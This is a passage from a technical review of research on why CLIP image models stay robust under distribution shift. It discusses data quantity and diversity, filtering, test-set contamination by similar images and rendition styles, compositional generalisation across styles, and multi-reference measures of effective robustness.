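In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed one property of the pretraining data at a time to find out why ImageNet pretraining raises the trend on iWildCam. They fine-tuned every network on iWildCam's wildlife photographs and measured performance with an F1 score that weights rare and common species equally.

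| Property | What they compared | Robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Full ImageNet down to 5,000 images | Fell with fewer images; 25,000 still helped, 5,000 did not |
| Fineness of labels | 1,000 categories merged into as few as 5 | Fell somewhat; even 5 categories helped |
| Kind of category | Only objects or only animals | About the same |
| Number of categories | More categories with fewer images each, same total | About the same |
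| Variety within a category | 4, 8 or 12 subcategories under each label | About the same |
| Source | ImageNet, iNaturalist, AI-generated pictures, fractals | Similar for the first three at 150,000 images; lower for fractals |

The animal result is surprising because the final task involves only animals. Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data is the main factor and that image diversity has little effect.

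This result is evidence against variety of categories as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, at least on iWildCam. It also seems to contradict the broader view that CLIP is robust because its data are diverse, but the experiments varied diversity only within narrow limits. They hardly tested variety of style, because adding subcategories of bird to a set of bird photographs does not add drawings of birds.

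The finding on quantity also depends on fine-tuning. A fine-tuned network learns from two distributions, and a larger pretraining set may simply give the pretraining distribution more influence, as changing the proportions of a mixture does. When Ramanujan and colleagues trained CLIP on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION images and tested it zero-shot, the trends on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch hardly changed. The benefit of quantity also seems to have a limit on iWildCam, where OpenAI's CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million images, lay on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet.

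Other shifts may respond differently. Ramanujan and colleagues repeated some of the tests on DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. For most pairs of styles, pretraining on ImageNet did not change the trend. It did help networks fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but merging ImageNet's labels into 232 categories removed the benefit. The same change had made little difference on iWildCam.

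### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined how often each thing a model has to recognise appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and searched for them in five training sets, counting an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also detected it. Across ten CLIP models, accuracy followed roughly

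accuracy on a concept = a + b · log(number of training images showing it)

Going from 100 to 1,000 training images of a concept adds about as many points of accuracy as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This relationship remained after the 50 million images most similar to the test sets were removed from a LAION training set of 200 million, although accuracy fell. The Let It Wag! test set covers 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

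This helps explain why CLIP recognises some categories much better than others, but it probably doesn't explain effective robustness. ImageNet and its shifted test sets share their categories, so extra pictures of tortoises should raise accuracy on both. Udandarao and colleagues also found that concept frequencies in CC12M and YFCC have a correlation of 0.97, yet the CC12M model in the table of sources is five points ahead of the YFCC model under shift and only one point ahead on ImageNet. The correlation may mostly reflect the most common concepts, but differences in category frequency are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

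Combinations of concepts could matter more, since ObjectNet puts familiar objects in unusual places. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP models could match captions with photographs of objects that had never appeared together in training. The models did nearly as well as on familiar combinations, and the frequency of each individual object predicted their success.

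*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. On artificial images that paired an ImageNet object with an accessory, CLIP's accuracy correlated at 0.99 with how strongly the concepts were associated in the training data. The artificial pairings may be stranger than anything in ordinary photographs, which could explain the disagreement. Neither paper measured effective robustness.

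### Filtering mostly moves models along the trend

Most developers now filter a huge pool of web images for training data. Gadre and colleagues compared filters on a benchmark built from Common Crawl pools. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) used the same benchmark to test a small CLIP model as a filter. They had trained the model on 357 million pairs of images and verified captions, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two captioned photo collections.

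The table shows results for a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. The last column gives each model's distance from a line drawn on the logit scale through the models trained on unfiltered pools of 1.28 and 12.8 billion pairs.

| What the filter keeps | ImageNet | Average under shift | Distance from unfiltered line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45.9% | 37.8% | 0 |
| English captions and images of reasonable size | 51.6% | 42.3% | −0.2 |
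| Captions that name an ImageNet concept | 56.1% | 46.5% | +0.3 |
| Captions that fit the image, according to OpenAI's CLIP | 57.8% | 47.4% | −0.3 |
| Images that resemble ImageNet's | 57.2% | 45.4% | −1.8 |
| Images that pass both of the previous two filters | 63.1% | 50.8% | −1.6 |
| Pairs chosen by the fine-tuned filtering network | 67.8% | 54.0% | −2.8 |

Filtering raises accuracy by up to 22 points on ImageNet and 16 under distribution shift, but none of the filters lifts a model clearly above the line. Gadre and colleagues also report that models from all their filters follow a single trend, well above the trend for ImageNet-trained models. So the effective robustness comes from the unfiltered web pool, and filtering mainly adds accuracy.

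Filters that favour images resembling ImageNet's leave models slightly below the line. Selecting captions that name ImageNet concepts does not have this effect, probably because it keeps images such as a drawing of a tortoise, which has the right name but does not look like an ImageNet photograph. The line is based on only two models of different sizes, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

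Nguyen and colleagues proved, for their two-class model, that filtering with a more robust model improves robustness. The result for OpenAI's CLIP does not necessarily contradict this theorem. At the largest scale, a model trained on OpenAI's data scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% under distribution shift, within half a point of the trend line for models trained on the unfiltered pool. If CLIP is no more robust than those models, the theorem does not predict a gain from using it as a filter.

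How developers use ImageNet also matters. Fang, Jose and colleagues found that adding ImageNet to the training data improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. When they instead used ImageNet to fine-tune the filter, accuracy improved on every shift. This gain is useful in practice, even if it is slightly smaller than the trend would predict from the gain on ImageNet.

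Later filters show the same tendency. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) trained a scoring model to favour the image-text pairs that most improve results on target tasks such as ImageNet. On a pool of about 120 million pairs, their best ImageNet accuracy was 40.1%, against 38.1% for the best earlier combination of filters. This gain barely carried over under distribution shift, where the scores were 31.1% and 31.0%.

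*Mind the Tail* (2026) suggests that selecting for breadth, using subsets of ImageNet that cover a wide range of visual concepts, could do better. This improved validation accuracy only modestly over random selection, but it gave the best results of any method tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-D. The paper compares raw accuracies rather than models of equal reference accuracy, so the trend may account for part of the gains.

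### Variety of style

"Diversity" can also refer to where images and captions come from. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated captions into English so that filters would keep more images from the non-English web. Accuracy rose both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, but those gains alone do not show whether effective robustness changed.

Variety of visual style has a clearer effect. Gadre and colleagues trained one model on Shutterstock's photographs alone and another on the full collection, which adds illustrations and vector graphics. The photograph model scored 48.5% on ImageNet and 30.4% under shift, and the full-collection model scored 50.0% and 41.2%. The gain of nearly 11 points under shift is far more than any trend in these experiments would predict from a 1.5-point gain on ImageNet. A model trained on vector graphics alone scored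 12.6% on ImageNet and 22.3% under shift, so its effective robustness was extremely high, but its accuracy was too low for most uses.

Kempf and colleagues tested style more directly, using training sets of comparable size. CLIP models trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of DomainNet's sketches correctly. Replacing some of the photographs with clip art, infographics, paintings and crude doodles raised this to 30.1% without any added sketches. Including sketches of the tested categories as well raised it to 44.3%. The benefit depended on which styles were added, and no mixture of other styles improved accuracy on doodles much.

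However, style cannot explain all of CLIP's gain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that separating training images by style changed effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but barely changed it on shifts made up of ordinary photographs.

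## Whether the test styles were already in the training data

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches and other renditions are unfamiliar to a model trained on it. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many drawings, clip art and paintings. It may therefore do well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R because it trained on similar pictures, in which case its scores are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar images. Researchers have tested this explanation by training new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION.

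### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with training images that closely resemble particular test images. To measure how closely a training image resembled a test image, they ran both through the encoder of an existing CLIP model and compared the resulting vectors. Images with similar vectors tend to show similar things in a similar style. For each test image, they found the most similar training image, called its nearest neighbour.

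LAION-400M contained a closer neighbour than ImageNet's training set did for 98% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 88% of those in ImageNet-R, but for only 17% of ImageNet's validation images. It also contained near duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 18.

Similarity also predicted accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches with the most distant neighbours and 69% of those with duplicates. This correlation could be misleading, because a typical drawing of a common object is both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close neighbour. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images from the training set and retrained CLIP.

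Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x. For each test image, they calculated

m(t) = the highest s(t, x) for any x in ImageNet's training set

and removed every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than m(t). If the closest ImageNet picture to some sketch of a tortoise has a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION image above 0.6 has to go. They applied this rule to a version of LAION with 200 million images, from which they had already removed duplicates, and added ImageNet's own training images. After pruning, each test image had a nearest neighbour exactly as similar as the one in ImageNet.

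| Images removed | Number | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Too close to ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

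The ImageNet trend predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68.3% on ImageNet. Pruning therefore reduced ρ from about 36 points to about 31, so the closest images account for roughly 15% of the gain. After pruning against ImageNetV2, ρ on that test set was +3.9 by Andreassen and colleagues' fit. Copies and close lookalikes evidently help with sketches, but they are not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

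The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers measured image similarity with a CLIP model, which may miss resemblances that are relevant to another model. Similarity scores from a larger CLIP model were largely consistent with the first model's (rank correlations from 0.80 to 0.93), but both models could miss the same resemblances. Second, the rule limits only how close the nearest neighbour is, not how many others are almost as close. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images within 90% of the limit for at least one test sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000.

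Mayilvahanan and colleagues' larger cuts suggest that these other neighbours matter. When they removed 50 to 150 million images, starting with those closest to the test images, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random, so broad resemblance to the test images contributed a good deal. When they instead discarded the 100 million images least like the six test sets, which made up half of the training data, average accuracy on those sets stayed at 50.7%, so the discarded images had contributed almost nothing.

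### Removing a whole style

This kind of pruning keeps drawings that don't resemble any particular test image, but a model may still learn from them how drawings depict objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not removed sketches as a category, partly because the category's boundary is hard to define. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a 2024 paper by several of the same researchers, takes up this problem and distinguishes sample contamination, where copies of test images appear in the training data, from domain contamination, where other images in the same style do.

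Removing a style from 200 million images requires an automatic way to recognise it. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by their texture. Pictures with fine texture, including some realistic computer graphics, count as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand counts as ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

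The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels. They made the classifiers strict enough that, on the validation images, 98% of the "natural" classifications and 98% of the "rendition" classifications were correct. As a result, the classifiers left 64% of LAION in neither group.

At their strict setting, these classifiers found about 16 million clear renditions in the 200-million-image set, and at least 11 million of them remained after Mayilvahanan and colleagues had pruned the set against all six test sets. At the same setting, they found only about 5,000 in ImageNet's training set, or 0.4% of its images. The pruned CLIP models had therefore trained on far more renditions than any ImageNet model, even though their training data contained no closer matches to the test images than ImageNet does.

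The 57 million images that the classifier accepted as natural became a new training set, LAION-Natural. The researchers trained one CLIP model on it and others on sets of the same size that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs (including ImageNet's validation set) and seven sets of renditions.

| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
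|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Random images from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged. The last column excludes test images that are not clearly renditions. In ImageNet-R, for example, the team labelled 1,000 images and found 22 natural and 119 ambiguous. The difference between the two models is larger on the cleaned sets because the model trained on photographs no longer benefits from photographs in the test.

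Even a modest share of renditions appears to be enough. The random LAION set contains an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, yet the model trained on it did about as well as the one trained on 13 million, perhaps helped by the many ambiguous images. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models therefore learn something from photographs that carries over to drawings, though much less efficiently than they learn it from drawings. On plots of effective robustness, models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of image fell between those trained on either kind alone, much as Nguyen and colleagues had found for mixtures of web sources.

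The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because even a strict classifier makes mistakes. LAION-Natural may include several hundred thousand images that are not natural, so a model that had seen no renditions might score below 22%. The researchers also did not check whether removing renditions changed which objects appear in the training set, though a large loss of objects would probably have lowered accuracy on photographs too, and that accuracy did not fall. The largest training set had 57 million images, compared with CLIP's 400 million. But on most of the cleaned rendition sets, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on equally large random LAION sets. This proportion barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

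### The gain on photographs

Removing the renditions did not lower effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so renditions in CLIP's training data cannot explain why CLIP beats the trend on those test sets.

The plots in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* show that CLIP keeps a lead over ImageNet models on photographs even when every recognisable rendition is removed from its training data. The abstract's claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unfamiliar data is therefore too broad for CLIP's robustness as a whole, though it fairly describes much of the gain on renditions.

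Still, this does not prove that CLIP generalises to unfamiliar photographs. LAION-Natural contains photographs from all over the web, and some may show household objects from odd angles, as ObjectNet does. The earlier pruning experiment is evidence that such photographs don't explain CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet. Neither LAION-400M nor ImageNet contained near duplicates of ObjectNet images, and removing the LAION images that were too similar to ObjectNet's lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The model trained on the pruned data still scored 43.7% on ObjectNet, seven points more than a ResNet-101 whose ImageNet accuracy was over eight points higher.

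But this shows only that close matches are unimportant. None of these studies removed all casual indoor snapshots, as the 2024 team removed renditions, and such a category would be hard to define. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note the same difficulty with ImageNet-A, whose images have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Domain contamination is therefore largely untested for photographs. Part of CLIP's lead may also come from matching models only on ImageNet accuracy, since CLIP was trained on a different distribution.

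### Recombining styles and categories

The two LAION studies seem to conflict about renditions. Removing the sketches most like the test images did little harm, but removing all renditions did a lot. Both results would make sense if CLIP can learn what a sketch looks like from sketches of other objects and what a tortoise looks like from photographs, and then recognise a sketch of a tortoise. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

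Kempf and colleagues tested this by controlling which categories appeared in which styles. They used DomainNet, which has 345 categories in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and crude doodles (called quickdraw). They combined these images with ImageNet-Captions and trained CLIP models on mixtures of roughly equal size. They tested every model on the same 15 categories, such as banana, lion and saxophone, but the model could answer with any of the 345.

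Each column of the table is for one test style. "The 15" means images of the 15 tested categories in that style, and only the last mixture includes them.

| Training mixture | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs and every style except the tested one | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
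| Photographs and the tested style, without the 15 | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| All styles, without the 15 | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| All styles, with the 15 | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

The first four rows are the mixtures that Kempf and colleagues compared, and the last indicates what is achievable. On sketches, training on the other styles closed 43% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the one that had seen sketches of the tested categories. CLIP can therefore generalise to an unfamiliar style to some extent, rather than only recognise images like those it has already seen. However, most of the benefit for sketches came from clip art and paintings, while infographics and doodles contributed little, and adding other styles did not improve performance on paintings.

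The 44.3% for sketches is only a rough upper limit. Accuracy reached 50.3% when the training set contained only photographs and sketches and included the 15. Closing the gap required adding nearly all the available sketches of the tested categories, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added.

### Why sketches of other categories did not help at first

Surprisingly, training on sketches of the other 330 categories (third row of the table) left accuracy on the 15 at 19.2%, no better than training on photographs. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in its training data belonged to one of the 330 categories, so when given a sketch of a lion, it tended to predict one of those instead of "lion".

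To check this, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of categories that were not among the possible answers. This made the shortcut useless in the test, but accuracy still rose from 19.2% to 27.1%. When the training data also included all the other styles, adding these sketches raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%. The 36.9% is 70% of the way from the photograph-only model's 19.2% to the 44.3%, and it was reached with no DomainNet sketches of the tested categories.

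This gives a new interpretation of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' pruning experiment. Their pruned models were trained on photographs of everything, many kinds of rendition and millions of sketches, but not on the sketches closest to the test images. Their training data was thus much like that of Kempf and colleagues' 36.9% model, and the small loss on ImageNet-Sketch (from 50.2% to 44.8%) is as expected if CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object. The 2024 result also fits, since LAION-Natural has hardly any drawings from which a model could learn the style.

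Kempf and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, because the analogy is not exact. The pruning rule ignored categories, so the pruned LAION set may still have contained sketches of tortoises that didn't look too much like any test image. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from these sketches rather than from recombination.

Kempf and colleagues' experiment is also small, with about half a million images in the main training sets. When they used CC12M as the base, the gain on sketches from adding other styles shrank from about 12 points to 3, measured in single runs. They attribute this partly to sketches already in CC12M, and the CC12M "photograph" model did score 48.3% on sketches. The effect was in the same direction with two transformer encoders and with a different contrastive loss. They propose repeating the work on LAION-Natural, but lacked the computing power to do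 it.

Other work gives indirect support at larger scale. Wiedemer and colleagues also found that models trained on LAION-400M succeeded with unseen combinations of objects, but their automatic tagging could not identify styles. They expect the result to extend to combinations of texture and shape, but did not test this. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data and the variety of combinations separately. They found that generalisation to new combinations depended on variety, and that more data alone was not enough. Existing CLIP and DINO models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

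### The failure on doodles

Quickdraw is the clearest case where recombination failed. A model trained on all styles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from categories that had appeared as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from categories that had appeared only in other styles.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. DomainNet has no captions, so they had generated some from templates, and about half named the style, as in "a quickdraw of a lion". Naming the style might cause CLIP to represent doodles separately from other images. When they used only neutral captions such as "an image of a lion", the vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on unseen categories stayed near zero, at 0.7%.

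For each category and style, they then identified the neurons that contributed most to the networks' answers, together with their strongest connections, and compared these circuits across styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.268 for the rest. Infographics, which had also gained little from the other styles, were second lowest at 0.246. In a separate analysis of models based on CC12M, adding styles increased the overlap between the most important features for photographs and those for renditions of the same category, by about 7 points for clip art and 4 for sketches.

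This suggests that CLIP generalises when it processes drawn and photographed lions in much the same way, and fails when it processes doodles separately. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and the differences are small. The researchers did not test whether making a network share more of its processing improves accuracy. Less sharing could also be a result of the failure, since a network that does not recognise a doodle as a lion is unlikely to activate its lion neurons.

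*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers trained on 20 DomainNet photographs per category plus artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The prompts asked for images in each style. Accuracy rose considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches but again little on quickdraw doodles, probably because the generator could not produce such simple line drawings. This is another case of domain contamination, since the generator supplied artificial sketches even though the classifier never saw DomainNet's own.

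### Ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures

If training on a variety of styles makes CLIP more robust, it should also help a classifier trained on labels. Kempf and colleagues tested this by training ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on the same mixtures. Adding the other styles raised the classifier's accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%, a slightly larger gain than CLIP's.

| Tested style | Style absent from training: CLIP | Style absent: classifier | All styles, without the 15: CLIP | All styles, without the 15: classifier |
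|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 27.4% | 30.8% | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| Paintings | 33.8% | 35.7% | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| Quickdraw | 4.8% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Sketches | 30.1% | 27.4% | 28.1% | 22.2% |

Kempf and colleagues describe CLIP as consistently more robust, based on plots that compare models at equal reference accuracy, but the accuracies in the table are more mixed. When the tested style was absent from training, the classifier was ahead on three of these four styles and also on infographics (14.5% against 13.6%). When training included other categories in the tested style, CLIP was ahead on all four. The classifier seems to be hurt more than CLIP by a shortcut, which is to assign any sketch to one of the categories it saw as sketches in training. Replacing those sketches with sketches of unrelated things raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 30.1%.

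So the benefit of varied styles does not depend on captions. CLIP's remaining advantage may come from richer text, as Kempf and colleagues suggest, but most of the renditions in this experiment had captions containing little more than a category name and sometimes a style. The contrastive loss, or the larger set of 895 categories the classifier had to learn, might explain the advantage equally well.

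### Replies and harder tests

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, question how much it matters that similar images appear in the pretraining data. They took CLIP models fine-tuned on several styles from DomainBed datasets and tested them on a style left out of the fine-tuning. An image's similarity to the nearest LAION-400M image predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment was a much better predictor. They define it as the similarity, before fine-tuning, between an image's vector and the vector for its correct category name. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones.

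Teterwak and colleagues conclude that having similar images in the training data is not enough, and that accuracy depends on how well the model learned from them. This usefully corrects a simple lookup theory, but it hardly conflicts with domain contamination. Alignment measures whether CLIP already associates a picture with the right word, so it should predict accuracy whatever caused the association. They make no claim about how the alignment arose, and earlier exposure to the style is one obvious possibility.

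*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet got worse on datasets that differ more from ImageNet, and interprets this as consistent with contamination. This is weak evidence of contamination, because fine-tuning on ImageNet can reduce CLIP's accuracy on other kinds of images whether or not CLIP saw them in training.

A more direct approach is to build test images that are unlikely to exist on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that LAION already contains blurred, noisy and compressed images much like those in the standard corruption benchmark. They devised six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from hundreds of small unrelated pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines, or covering it with stickers. They applied these to ImageNet validation images, grouped into 16 broad categories, and tested 58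 models and 19 people.

The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, although people still did better on the most severe version of the vertical lines. This counts against the idea that modern models can handle only what they have seen. But training on the distortions still helped a great deal. A large model pretrained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 99.8% on undistorted images, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the stickers. After training on images with the same distortions, it scored 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the stickers.

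Li and colleagues did not measure effective robustness, and they used synthetic shifts, on which results predicted those on natural shifts poorly in the 2020 testbed. They also compared the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people on each distortion, which favours the models somewhat. Still, the results on mosaics and stickers resemble those on sketches, where CLIP models could do a good part of the task without training on the test style and did much better after training on it.

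## Whether the gain depends on the choice of reference test set

Even when researchers remove renditions from its training data, CLIP is more accurate on other test sets of ordinary photographs than models with the same ImageNet accuracy. But those models were trained on ImageNet, and CLIP was not. In 2023, Shi and colleagues argued that this mismatch can make a model look robust when it is not.

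### How the ranking reverses

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. With ImageNet as the reference, the trend line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' earlier finding. With a test set of YFCC images as the reference, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

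The gain can depend on the reference test set because a model usually does best on images from the source it was trained on. Suppose model A was trained on ImageNet and model B on YFCC, and the two are equally accurate on the shifted test set.

| Invented figures | ImageNet | YFCC test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 62% | 57% |
| Model B, trained on YFCC | 62% | 70% | 57% |

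Under the invented trend from the earlier example, an ordinary model with 70% accuracy on the reference test set should get about 57% on the shifted one, and a model with 62% should get about 49%. With ImageNet as the reference, A has a ρ of zero and B has a ρ of +8. If YFCC models follow the same trend on their own test set, using YFCC as the reference swaps the two values. Neither model handles the shift better than the other. Each scores lower on the test set that matches the other's training data, so the trend predicts a lower shifted accuracy for it when that set is the reference.

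The choice of reference test set also matters for classifiers trained without captions. When Shi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.2 with CIFAR-10 as the reference, ImageNet-trained classifiers had an average ρ of +3.9. With ImageNet as the reference, they fell below the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. This is another possible explanation for Miller and colleagues' finding that ImageNet networks deviate from the CIFAR-10 trend.

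The reversal is not always complete. On ImageNet-R with YFCC as the reference, the YFCC and ImageNet models were about level.

### A plane instead of a line

Shi and colleagues' remedy is multi-reference effective robustness, which holds accuracy on several reference test sets fixed, one for each training source. With accuracies x and y on two reference test sets, the predicted accuracy is

β(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b))

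and ρ is still the measured accuracy under the shift minus the prediction. Ordinary least squares determines w₁, w₂ and b. On the logit scale, the predictions form a plane. In the invented example, a plane with equal weights predicts the same shifted accuracy for A and B, so both have a ρ of zero.

YFCC and LAION have no category labels, so Shi and colleagues assigned them by word matching, much as Fang and colleagues had, using the tags of YFCC images and the full captions of LAION images. From each category with at least 100 matched images, they kept 50 for testing and left them out of training. This produced test sets of 22,550 YFCC images in 451 categories and 20,400 LAION images in 408. Nobody corrected the labels by hand.

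The web-trained models were CLIP models with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 encoders, trained on up to 15 million image-text pairs. The ImageNet models were ordinary classifiers and some CLIP models trained on category names placed in a template sentence. The team also included models trained on random subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or LAION. They fitted one plane to 103 models for the YFCC comparison and another to 107 models for the LAION comparison.

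Adding the second reference reduced the YFCC models' average ρ over four shifted test sets from 2.59 to 0.77 points. The table shows the LAION comparison, where the change was larger. Each cell gives the result with ImageNet as the only reference, then the result with both references.

| Shifted test set | R² | Average ρ, ImageNet models | Average ρ, LAION models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992, 0.999 | −1.21, +0.05 | +1.42, −0.03 |
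| ImageNet-R | 0.216, 0.982 | −9.45, −0.54 | +9.48, −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281, 0.937 | −7.63, −0.72 | +8.71, −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849, 0.906 | −1.90, +1.14 | +4.24, +1.77 |
| Average | | −5.05, −0.02 | +5.96, 0.00 |

The single-reference values of ρ can't be compared directly with those in most other papers. Researchers usually fit the trend to ImageNet models alone, but Shi and colleagues fitted it to all 107 models, so the line runs between the ImageNet models and the LAION models. On ImageNet-R, the LAION models are therefore about 19 points ahead of the ImageNet models, not 9.5. The pooled fit also helps explain the R² of 0.216, because one line fits two separate groups badly even if each group has a tight trend.

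### Models left out of the fit

Shi and colleagues also tested models that were not used to fit the planes. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M had an average ρ of 22.6 points with one reference test set and 1.3 points with two. With two, they were within 1.4 points of the plane on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, however, their ρ fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, which is still more than five times the plane's average error for the models used to fit it.

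Those 7.5 points could be a benefit of training on 400 million images. They could also be an error of extrapolation, since OpenCLIP had far more training data than the models used to fit the plane, and a plane fitted to weak models may be wrong for stronger ones. Either way, the result is an exception to Shi and colleagues' conclusion that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers.

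SLIP, which adds SimCLR's image-only task to CLIP's training, is another possible exception. SLIP models trained on YFCC averaged a ρ of +3.2 with two references, compared with −1.3 for ordinary CLIP models that the same developers trained on YFCC. A different training source cannot explain this 4.5-point gap. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because SimCLR trains on altered copies of the images, which might count as changing the training distribution. They are equally cautious about WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and had a ρ of +4.7 when applied to LAION models.

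### Whether the plane could have shown a gain

The near-zero group averages are weaker evidence than they seem. In a three-dimensional plot of the two reference accuracies and the shifted accuracy, each group of models lies roughly along a line. If two of these lines are parallel, a single plane contains both, however far apart they are.

Suppose model B in the invented example scored 65% on the shifted test set instead of 57%, and every other YFCC model improved by the same amount in logits. The YFCC models would be more robust than before. But if the two groups' trends were parallel, the best-fitting plane's weights would change from about 0.47 for each reference test set to almost zero for ImageNet and 0.94 for YFCC, and both groups would still have an average ρ of zero.

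This can happen because the difference between a model's two reference accuracies is almost enough to identify its training source. The plane's predictions can then include any advantage shared by all models from one source. OpenCLIP's closeness to the plane on three shifts therefore mainly shows that it is about as robust as other LAION models, and LAION could still give all of them an advantage.

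The real data constrain the plane somewhat more than this example does. The trends for ImageNet and YFCC models are not quite parallel, and the models trained on mixtures fill the space between the groups. When Shi and colleagues left the models trained on ImageNet-LAION mixtures out of the fit, the plane still predicted those models' accuracy with an average error of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2 and 2.9 on ObjectNet. But Nguyen and colleagues found that robustness changes smoothly with the proportions of a mixture, so these models might lie close to the plane even if one source had a real advantage.

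The weights w₁ and w₂ would help settle this, but Shi and colleagues report only how well the planes fit. Comparing the plane with a simpler baseline of two parallel lines, one for each source, would also help. If the lines fitted equally well, the second accuracy would add little information beyond identifying the source.

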